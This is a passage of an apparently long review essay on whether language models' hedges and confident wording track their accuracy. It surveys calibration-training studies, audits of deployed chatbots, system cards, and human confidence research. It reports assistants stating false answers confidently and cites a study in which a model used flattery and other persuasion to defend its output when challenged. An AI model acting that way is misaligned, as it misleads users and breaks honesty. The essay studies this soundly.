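*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) reports a much clearer relation between hedges and accuracy. Pham and Tran tested systems that answer questions using retrieved facts, some of which the researchers had made false. One question was which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, and the retrieved fact named Western Australia. The system repeated this, then said that, as far as it knew, the fact was incorrect and the state was Victoria.

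The table shows how often the second part of such answers, the model's own claim, was right.

| Wording of the model's own claim | Qwen3.5 35B, number | Qwen3.5 35B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, number | Llama 3.1 8B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
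| No such word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy fell with each weaker expression, for both models. The levels of confidence came from a small separate network, not from the models themselves. Each model first wrote out its knowledge as short notes, and the network estimated how likely each note was to be true. Pham and Tran had trained this network on about 24,000 notes, with labels from Wikidata and from their own changes to the facts. A rule turned each estimate into "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly", and they prompted the model to match those hedges in its answer. The result shows that a network can learn which of a model's statements are likely to be true, and that the model can convey the network's estimates to a reader.

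Even the supplied hedges did not express only the chance of being right. Pham and Tran raised the confidence of notes that bore directly on the answer and lowered it for side facts. If *p* is the estimated chance that a note is true, the confidence that determines its hedge is

$$c = \frac{pU}{pU + (1-p)}$$

where *U* is 2 for a note known to be useful and 0.25 for a side fact. With a 50 percent chance of being true, a useful note gets a confidence of 67 percent and the phrase "I believe". A side fact with the same chance gets 20 percent and "I am not sure, but possibly".

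The missing hedges matter more. Qwen used none of these expressions in about two-thirds of its answers, and 41 percent of those answers were wrong. Suppose a reader ranks such answers between "I am confident" and "I believe". The AUROC is then about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. If the reader treats them as fully confident, it falls to 0.55 for Qwen and 0.61 for Llama. (The prompt suggested opening the model's own claim with "As far as I know", so some of these answers may have sounded slightly tentative anyway.)

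The separate network also needed training on each model's own notes. The version trained on Qwen's notes separated Llama's true notes from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. After retraining on Llama's notes, it reached 0.82 to 0.83.

### Prompts that ask a model to reflect

Prompting is the easiest fix to apply because it needs no extra training. MetaFaith, developed by Liu and colleagues, is a method for writing system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts. The most effective kind described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by up to 61 percent, with accuracy largely unchanged.

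To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging advice. The table gives average cMFG scores on PopQA for the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Hedging advice only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
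| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The hedging advice accounts for about half to four-fifths of the improvement. For three of the four models, it added more than the description of self-awareness did, though Liu and colleagues call the description crucial.

Uniform hedging can reach a score of 0.75, and none of the scores is higher, so they don't show that the models hedged on the doubtful answers in particular. Liu and Cohan found that such a prompt made a model's hedges less distinct, which suggests that the prompts mainly made the models hedge more.

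Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers 83 percent of the time. The paper's abstract describes this as a win over "original generations", but the experiment compared MetaFaith answers with answers to a prompt that simply asked the model to express uncertainty. The judges agreed closely with one another, so the preference was real. But it doesn't show that the hedges appeared in the false answers, because people may prefer careful phrasing for its own sake.

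Liu and colleagues also combined the simple request with three methods designed to match confidence to accuracy, and concluded that such methods harm faithfulness. One method, temperature scaling, changed faithfulness scores by anywhere from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. The other two lowered every score to between 0.10 and 0.29. Most of those scores are so low that they probably reflect empty confidence bins as well as any real harm.

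### Training on the model's own doubts

Eikema and colleagues came close to running the test of imitation proposed above, in which a model learns from hedges that match its own uncertainty. In their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, they drew ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the other nine. A second model then worked a matching phrase into the answer, from "impossible" for the lowest agreement to "certain" for the highest, and they fine-tuned the original model on the results. In a simpler version, they added the phrase as a separate sentence at the end.

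| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, phrase at the end | Trained, phrase within the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

These are also cMFG scores. The two highest, both from OLMo models, exceed what uniform hedging could achieve, so those models must have learned, at least in part, which answers to hedge. The larger OLMo model scored nearly as high on Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), which were not in its training data. The study lacks the comparison model with randomly placed hedges. That comparison would have been most useful for Tülu 3, because uniform hedging could also produce its score of 0.71.

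Preparing the examples took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on a single processor. OLMo 2 13B lost 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy when trained to put the phrase within the answer. If so little training can change how a model expresses uncertainty, its usual plain tone is more likely a default than a fixed limit.

The new wording was sometimes odd. OLMo 2 13B described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on more than half the PopQA questions. If it said it was impossible that someone directed a film, a reader would probably take this as a confident denial rather than a very doubtful suggestion. The judge model avoided this problem because its instructions included examples of how to score these phrases, which the researchers changed to match when they trained with a different set. People without such a guide might find the answers less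 clear than the scores imply.

About one answer in ten became less faithful. The largest drops occurred when the model was internally confident but now sounded too doubtful. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong when its repeated answers agree.

### Rewards for informative answers

Training can also reward a model for what a reader learns from its answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues score a text by the forecasts a reader can make from it. The text scores badly if it leads the reader to put a high probability on something false. Eikema and colleagues describe the training as combining fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, applied to long answers that contain several claims. LACIE (2024) trains a model against a simulated listener, so that the model learns to convince the listener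 only when its answer is right.

Scoring forecasts has an advantage over measuring calibration alone. The table compares calibration error with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the readers' forecasts. It uses the same 1,000 invented answers as before, with the same readings of 95 and 50 percent. Lower is better for both measures.

| Wording | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
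|---|---|---|
| The original mix of 840 plain and 160 hedged answers | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Every answer sounds 60 percent certain | 0 | 0.24 |
| Hedges on all 400 wrong answers and no right ones | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Calibration error favors hedging every answer equally. Hedging this way also improves the Brier score somewhat, because the hedged answers are less misleading than the originals, but the score improves much more when the hedges are on the answers more likely to be wrong. Training a model to lower its Brier score therefore rewards it for identifying which of its answers are doubtful.

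Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of this kind for numerical confidence ratings. A model that states a confidence of *q* earns 2*q* − *q*² if its answer is right and loses *q*² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *c*, the average reward is

$$c\,(2q - q^2) - (1-c)\,q^2 = 2cq - q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its actual chance of being right, *c*. This maximum is *c*², so answering more accurately also increases the reward.

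After training, accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, while calibration error fell from 38 to 5 percentage points. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70 percent fell from 89 to 4 percent. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166 (lower is better). Had it simply learned to rate every answer at a low 35.8 percent, the score would have been 0.358 × 0.642 ≈ 0.230, so its ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones to a fair degree.

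Guo and colleagues also examined the model's activations and concluded that the training had sharpened an existing confidence signal. This fits the earlier evidence from probes and suggests that the original ratings were overconfident partly because they did not reflect information already available in the model.

A second experiment trained a model to write a fixed "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it reached a doubtful step.

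| Answer | Marker | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 5 |
| Right | Yes | 3.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong | No | −2 |

With these rewards, using the marker pays when the chance *c* of being right satisfies

$$3.5c > 5c - 2(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. Average accuracy also rose, from 17.7 to 28.5 percent, but part of the gain probably came from better formatting, because the untrained model often failed to write its final answer on the required line.

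In a separate test of when to look up more evidence, 83 percent of the answers that the trained system flagged were wrong. The trained model got about 71 percent of the factual questions wrong, so if the questions in this test were equally hard, the figure for randomly flagged answers would have been only about 12 points lower.

Both experiments changed a signal that software can read easily, either a number or a fixed marker. Neither rewarded the model for changing the wording of its answer, so the model could still state a false date without hedging and then give a confidence of 20 percent.

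## Errors and hedges in deployed assistants

Most laboratory tests of wording send questions straight to a model. People use the same models inside products, where the company may add hidden instructions, a web search, and a layout of headings and links. Researchers who audit a product record the answers its users would see. Most audits count only errors, and the few that also consider wording seldom compare it between right and wrong answers.

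### ChatGPT's programming answers in 2023

One early audit examined errors in one set of answers and style in another. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers checked each reply against the site's accepted answer and other sources, and counted it as incorrect if it contained even one factual, conceptual, coding or terminology error. By this standard, 52 percent of the replies were incorrect. Some of the mistakes were basic, such as a loop set to run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10.

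The 52 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 it depended on the choice of questions. The sample had about equal numbers of the site's most viewed, averagely viewed and least viewed questions. ChatGPT got 55 percent of the most viewed ones right and 42 percent of the least viewed. If people mostly asked it about common problems, its error rate in ordinary use was probably somewhat lower than 52 percent.

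The researchers compared the style of ChatGPT's answers with that of answers written by people on a separate set of 2,000 questions, using a program that counts words in various categories.

| Kind of language | ChatGPT compared with people |
|---|---|
| "Clout", a broad score for powerful, confident or influential language | 13% higher |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 10% lower |
| Words of certainty, such as "always" | 4% lower, which could be due to chance |

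ChatGPT used words of certainty no more often than people did by this count, although Kabir and colleagues quote "this will certainly fix it" as typical of its manner. It sounded more confident partly because it hedged less. The analysis does not separate ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the tone differed between them.

Twelve programmers, most of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They chose from eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and had 20 minutes to search the web and run the code. They failed to recognize ChatGPT's incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. In interviews afterwards, seven said that its logical explanations and readable solutions had made wrong answers look right, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The study did not vary the wording of the answers, so these interviews are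 its only evidence that style caused the misjudgments.

The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 35 percent of comparisons, and 77 percent of those answers were incorrect. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so choosing its answers at random would have produced wrong ones about 63 percent of the time. Participants chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 77 and 63 percent could easily be due to chance.

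### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University came closer to measuring the link between tone and accuracy, because it counted expressions of doubt for at least one product. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, introduce the test, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the results. (CJR is the *Columbia Journalism Review*.)

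In February 2025, the researchers picked 20 news publishers, drew ten articles at random from each, and selected an excerpt from every article by hand. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3.

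More than 60 percent of the answers were wrong, ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. According to CJR, most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it appears" or "might", or reported that they could not find the article. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered.

CJR gives counts of expressed doubt only for ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 134 of the 200 articles wrong, expressed doubt in 15 replies and never declined to answer. CJR does not say how many of those 15 replies were wrong, but the totals limit how useful the doubts could have been. The table counts the other 66 replies as right.

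| | All 15 doubts on wrong answers | All 15 doubts on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with no sign of doubt | 119 of 134 (89%) | 134 of 134 (100%) |
| Confident error rate | 119 of 185 (64%) | 134 of 185 (72%) |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT's overall error rate was 67 percent, and a reader who ignored every reply that expressed doubt would have lowered it by at most three points. The best possible AUROC is 0.56, the same value that Sadi and colleagues measured for open models.

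In *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, Nolan (2025) reported the combined error rate as the share of answers that were "confidently wrong". This is about right for ChatGPT, since between 60 and 67 percent of its replies were wrong and expressed no doubt, but it can't be right for Copilot, which declined more than half the questions. For the other six tools, the published results do not show how many wrong answers contained a hedge.

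CJR's use of "confidently incorrect" conflates tone with willingness to answer. It reports that the paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also had higher error rates, mainly because they gave definite answers where they could have declined. A tool that declines fewer questions can give more right and more wrong answers without wording any of them more firmly.

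The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The researchers checked the article, the publisher and the web address, and marked a reply as partially incorrect if only some of these were right. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 links led to error pages, so broken links may account for much of its 94 percent error rate, even where it named the right article.

The results also don't give a general error rate for AI search. The excerpts were easy to trace with Google, but few people ask a chatbot to identify an article from a quotation. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the researchers expected a tool to decline in those cases. They ran each query only once and warn that another run would probably produce different replies. These conditions make this a good test of how a product behaves when it can't find the answer, which is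 when a hedge would be most useful.

The Tow Center does not appear to have repeated the test in 2026. In January, CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) discussed a smaller test by *Wired*, which asked several chatbots about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some gave very inaccurate answers, and the article quotes a flat denial, "That didn't happen." Such cases show that chatbots still make firm false statements about breaking news, but they don't establish how often this happens.

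### News questions from public broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much broader audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from ones that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

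The audit found significant problems with accuracy in 20 percent of the answers. Including problems with sources, context, opinion presented as fact, and slanted wording raised the share to 45 percent. The audit did not rate tone, so it gives examples of overconfidence but no figure for how many false answers sounded confident.

The clearest example came from Gemini. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Also in the audit, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

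Other examples concern different faults. ChatGPT wrote that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". The journalists objected to the authoritative tone, not to a factual error, and such a claim has no simple right answer to compare with its tone. They also complained that polished summaries and long lists of sources made answers look reliable. Those features may well influence readers, but they are not part of decisiveness.

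The assistants in the audit declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, a set that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. Among the common questions alone, the 20 percent rate implies about 540 answers with significant accuracy problems, so these 17 refusals could have prevented only a tiny share of the errors.

In an earlier round, run by the BBC alone, the assistants had refused 3 percent of questions. The EBU links the drop to research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that the share of questions chatbots did not answer fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began to search the web, and it saw this as one reason they spread more false information. The BBC's own results do not fit that explanation well. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the BBC's part of the second, yet its share of answers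 with significant accuracy problems fell from 46 to 25 percent. Both the model and the product had changed between rounds, so a better model could have outweighed any harm from answering more questions.

A companion toolkit from the EBU lists "over-confident tone" as a separate problem. If a later audit rated every answer for this tone, including the accurate ones, researchers could calculate a confident error rate and an AUROC for news questions in several languages.

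### How the choice of questions changes the result

Results varied widely even among the EBU's 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions like the first would have reported a much higher overall rate for the same products.

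Audits published in 2026 have equally varied results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error. But Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when NPR and NewsGuard asked about them. The AI summaries above search results did worse, so accuracy depends on the type of product as well as the subject.

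Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) shows that a chatbot's accuracy can depend heavily on the form of the question. In February 2026, researchers gave six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting. The best three got between 94 and 96 percent right. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percent lower in a parallel test without listed options, and it fell much further when the researchers changed one detail in each question to a false one.

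| Model | Noticed the false detail | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

A model "noticed" the detail if it explicitly flagged or corrected it in its reasoning. The percentages imply that Gemini 3 Pro noticed the detail but still answered wrongly in at least 25 percent of cases, which make up more than half of its wrong answers. The same is true of Claude. Grok 4 often found the correct facts without noticing that the question contained a false detail. If users could see the flags, many errors from Gemini and Claude would have come with a warning, but the study does not report how the final answers were worded.

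About a third of the wrong answers to the ordinary questions arose because a chatbot had relied on a related source with different facts. For example, the researchers asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC Hindi report was 7 percent, but one model answered 10 after finding an English-language site with a figure of 10 to 12 percent. Stanford HAI notes that, in Hindi, chatbots gave little or no indication when they had switched sources in this way. A hedge based on the model's internal confidence might not help here, since the model could have high confidence in its reading of the wrong page.

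The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded something closer to internal confidence by asking chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. These answers were wrong because they lacked a caveat. Full Fact's transparency score covers source quality and the separation of fact from opinion as well as the communication of uncertainty, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a chatbot sounded too sure.

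If an assistant's answer to the same question changes from day to day, that is a warning that any one version may be wrong. Such changes are a less direct sign of the model's uncertainty than repeated sampling in a laboratory, because the company may have updated the product or a web search may have returned different pages.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* claims a trend toward more confident errors but gives no measure of confidence at two different dates. It describes false answers in "hyper-confident language" and mentions a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. The study is evidence of how a model defends an answer when challenged, not of how firmly it words its first reply or of any change over time.

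To establish a trend, researchers would have to ask successive versions of a product the same questions and score the wording of every answer, right or wrong. Audits are well suited to this because they capture natural wording from real products. They are much less suited to estimating how often people receive false answers, which would require a representative sample of the questions people ask.

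### What developers' own reports measure

Developers publish test results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The honesty chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests of factual hallucinations (false claims the model makes up) in several languages, tests of questions with false premises, and MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Judging by their names, these tests concern what the model asserts, not how firmly it says it. However, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, notes that the card's definition of honesty includes "expressing appropriate uncertainty", so part of the standard applies to wording.

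OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, also has sections on hallucinations and deception. These examples do not show whether developers measured tone in later cards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), or whether Google measures it for Gemini.

Such tests can be informative even without measuring tone, as results from the original GPT-5 card show. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues reproduce the card's SimpleQA figures for two small models.

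| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model was wrong about a third as often, mainly because it declined about half the questions. When it answered, it was wrong 54 percent of the time (26 out of 48), compared with 76 percent for o4-mini. The table doesn't show how many of those wrong answers contained a hedge, since a reply such as "I think it was 1962" counts as an answer. According to the same web page, OpenAI's Model Spec, its statement of how models should behave, holds that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Counting refusals measures only part of how well a model meets that standard.

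The refusals do seem to have fallen mostly on questions the newer model would have got wrong. If it had declined questions at random and otherwise knew as much as o4-mini, it would have got about 12 percent right instead of 22. On the same assumption, it declined about 65 percent of the questions it would have got wrong and 8 percent of those it would have got right, which gives an AUROC of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.65 - 0.08}{2} \approx 0.78$$

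This estimate is rough because the two models surely differ in what they know, but it is close to the 0.76 that Tao and colleagues found for GPT-5 mini's unprompted wording on SimpleQA with refusals included. Refusals alone could therefore have produced most of that score.

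## How well people's confidence predicts their accuracy

People also say false things firmly, so the weak link between tone and accuracy in language models needs a human baseline. If people's wording is equally uninformative, a reader loses little by asking a chatbot instead of a colleague. Psychologists have studied human confidence for decades, but mostly by asking people to rate it. They have much less evidence on how people word an answer when nobody has asked how sure they are.

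### Ratings on general-knowledge questions

In a typical experiment, a person chooses between two answers and then gives the probability that the choice is right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a research report from the early 1980s, uses the example "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" Someone who is guessing should say 50 percent, so the probabilities run from 50 to 100 percent. Researchers group the answers by stated probability and plot the share of right answers in each group as a calibration curve. The curve follows the diagonal if the person is perfectly calibrated and falls below it if the person is overconfident.

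Average overconfidence is the average confidence rating minus the share of right answers. It does not show whether a person is more confident when they are right. Suppose Maria and Tom each get 70 of 100 questions right, with an average rating of 90 percent. Maria rates every answer at 90 percent, while Tom rates his right answers at 100 percent and his wrong ones at about 67 percent. Both are overconfident by 20 percentage points, but the AUROC is 0.5 for Maria's ratings and 1 for Tom's.

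In *Calibration of Probabilities*, the standard review of this research (updated in 1982), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found that weather forecasters, who usually had years of practice at giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. Most other people were overconfident, especially on hard questions. On easy questions, people are often underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

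Two pilot tests in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) happen to show the effect clearly. In one, people matched a police composite picture to one of nine photographs. In the other, they judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The evidence strongly favored one option in some trials (strong evidence) and none in others (weak evidence). The table combines the published confidence figures for right and wrong choices.

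| Task | Evidence | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, nine options | Weak | 7% | 37% | 30 points |
| Faces, nine options | Strong | 73% | 63% | −10 points |
| Shapes, two options | Weak | 53% | 74% | 21 points |
| Shapes, two options | Strong | 91% | 86% | −5 points |

These gaps are rough, because people rated how sure they felt and may not have meant the numbers as probabilities. The ratings were still informative. When people had strong evidence about a face, their confidence averaged 71 percent for right choices and 44 percent for wrong ones.

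Part of the hard-easy effect is simple arithmetic. If ratings can't go below 50 percent and misleading questions bring accuracy down to 40 percent, even the most cautious person will be overconfident by ten points. If people get 98 percent right, they can't be overconfident by more than two points.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favor a more general explanation, which is that confidence is a noisy signal and responds less than accuracy does to a change in difficulty. A simple formula shows the consequence. Let *p* be the real chance of being right, *m* a middling level of confidence, and *r* the share of any change in *p* that shows up in confidence. Then

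$$\text{confidence} = m + r(p - m), \qquad \text{overconfidence} = (1-r)(m-p)$$

With *m* at 75 percent and *r* at 0.6, a person is overconfident by 10 points when *p* is 50 percent and underconfident by 8 points when *p* is 95 percent. The person's habits are the same in both cases, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the questions as much as on the person answering them.

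Practice can improve calibration, but the improvement does not always carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that trained people also did somewhat better on several related tasks but no better on two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

### Eyewitnesses

In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that a witness's confidence at the first police lineup is strongly related to accuracy under what they call "pristine" conditions. Courts have had good reason to distrust confident eyewitnesses, because in some wrongful convictions, witnesses who had been unsure at the lineup had become certain by the trial. Wixted and Wells accept that this distrust was reasonable when police commonly used questionable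 procedures.

Even a highly confident eyewitness identification is much less reliable when police don't follow the lineup rules that Forensic Resources lists. A lineup should contain only one suspect, who should not stand out from the others. The police should warn the witness that the offender may be absent. The officer in charge should not know who the suspect is, because an officer who knows could give it away. The officer should also record the witness's confidence at once, before anything can raise it.

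An invented example shows why the suspect should not stand out. Suppose police run 1,000 lineups, each with one suspect and five "fillers", people known to be innocent. The suspect is guilty in half of them. Witnesses confidently identify 300 of the guilty suspects. When the suspect is innocent, they confidently pick somebody 30 times. (For simplicity, they never confidently pick a filler when the suspect is guilty.)

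| | Fair lineup | Suspect stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Confident identifications of guilty suspects | 300 | 300 |
| Confident identifications of innocent suspects | 5 | 30 |
| Confident identifications of fillers | 25 | 0 |
| Share of identified suspects who are guilty | 98% | 91% |
| Share of all confident choices that are wrong | 9% | 9% |

The witnesses are equally good in both columns. In the fair lineup, most of their confident mistakes are choices of fillers, which the police immediately recognize as mistakes. Wixted and Wells's conclusion covers only the accuracy of suspect identifications, so it excludes these choices. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the confident error rates of language models, which include every confident mistake. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no similar way to recognize a false one.

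Other researchers debated how far the conclusion applies outside good lineups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Loftus and Greenspan (*If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, 2017) called the new findings important but noted that many real identifications take place under poorer conditions. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (*Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, 2017) replied, citing Wixted and Wells's analyses, that confidence can indicate accuracy under those conditions too. A jury might therefore learn more from a witness's initial confidence than from whether the lineup was pristine. Later critics agreed that initial confidence is more informative than researchers once thought, at least in some contexts, but considered some of the new claims too strong.

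The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a poor lineup, confident witnesses may be right more often than hesitant ones but still be wrong too often for a court to rely on them.

Lineup research usually compares different witnesses, since each makes a single identification. A chatbot user instead has to tell right answers from wrong ones given by the same source. Experiments on memory for text are closer to this. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, describe several in which people heard or read a short text, recalled details from it and rated their confidence in each. Participants were significantly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

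Eyewitness researchers have also faced the choice between wording and ratings. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, Arndorfer and Charman (2022) note that official advice used to favor recording a witness's confidence in the witness's own words, but now favors a scale of words or numbers. They say there is little research on whether this choice matters.

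### Hedges, pauses and intonation in speech

The closest human parallel to a chatbot's unprompted tone is ordinary speech. Smith and Clark (1993) asked people factual questions and compared how they answered with their "feeling of knowing", their own sense of whether they knew the answer. Without being prompted, unsure speakers tended to take longer to reply, say "um" or "uh", let their pitch rise as if asking a question, and add hedges such as "I guess" or "I think".

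Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated that study and then played the recorded replies to listeners, who judged how likely each speaker was to know the answer. The listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or had rising intonation.

For replies such as "I don't know", a delay had the opposite effect. A speaker who paused for a long time before giving up seemed more likely to know the answer than one who gave up at once, presumably because the pause suggested that the speaker half-remembered it. To check that the delay itself was responsible, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the same replies followed a pause of one second or five. Longer pauses again made speakers sound less certain of the answers they gave, and more likely to know the answer when they said they didn't. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" had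 the same two effects, and it made no difference which sound was used.

These experiments compare speech with the speaker's own sense of knowing, so they are closer to tests of faithful calibration than of linguistic calibration. A speaker who confidently remembers something false will probably answer quickly and without a hedge. To find out whether speech also reveals such errors, researchers must record the answer's accuracy and the speaker's confidence separately.

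In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) tested 40 people, each alone in front of a screen. A made-up word such as "bazin" flashed for 16 milliseconds. The person then saw two similar words, said aloud which one had appeared, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After discarding unclear recordings, the researchers had 9,033 spoken answers.

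Confident answers were louder, and their pitch rose and then fell, while doubtful ones showed the opposite pattern. The speakers had no audience, so these signals do not depend on an intention to communicate. Among answers that people rated with the same confidence, the right ones tended to have a higher pitch early in the word, so the voice contained information about accuracy that the rating did not. Software using only the sound scored about 60 percent at separating right answers from wrong ones. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The effect is real but too weak to be much use for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

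*The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) reports a similar result for memory. People studied faces and later picked them out from several options, saying only "Number One", "Number Two" and so on. They gave their correct answers sooner, faster, louder and at a higher pitch than their wrong ones. How soon and how fast they spoke helped predict accuracy even after the researchers accounted for their confidence ratings.

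The results for speed differed between the studies, however. People said right answers faster in the memory test, but in the test with flashed words, they took slightly longer to say answers they were confident in. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that the relation depends on the task, so a listener who doesn't know the task could misread a fast or slow reply.

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* that listeners judge both qualities from the same vocal pattern. A person who honestly sounds unsure may therefore seem less truthful, which gives people a reason to hide their doubt.

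A chatbot's written reply has no pitch or loudness, but it can express doubt in words, as the speakers in these experiments also did. The voice studies do not measure how well those words alone separate true answers from false ones.

### When one partner knows more than the other

Written conversation between people is a closer match, and Pulford and colleagues included it in one of their experiments. They tested the "confidence heuristic", the idea that people who know more express more confidence, and that others sensibly follow them. Pairs of students worked on the face and shape tasks from the pilot tests. On the main trials, one partner had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's. Each partner earned 40 pence if both chose the right option, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

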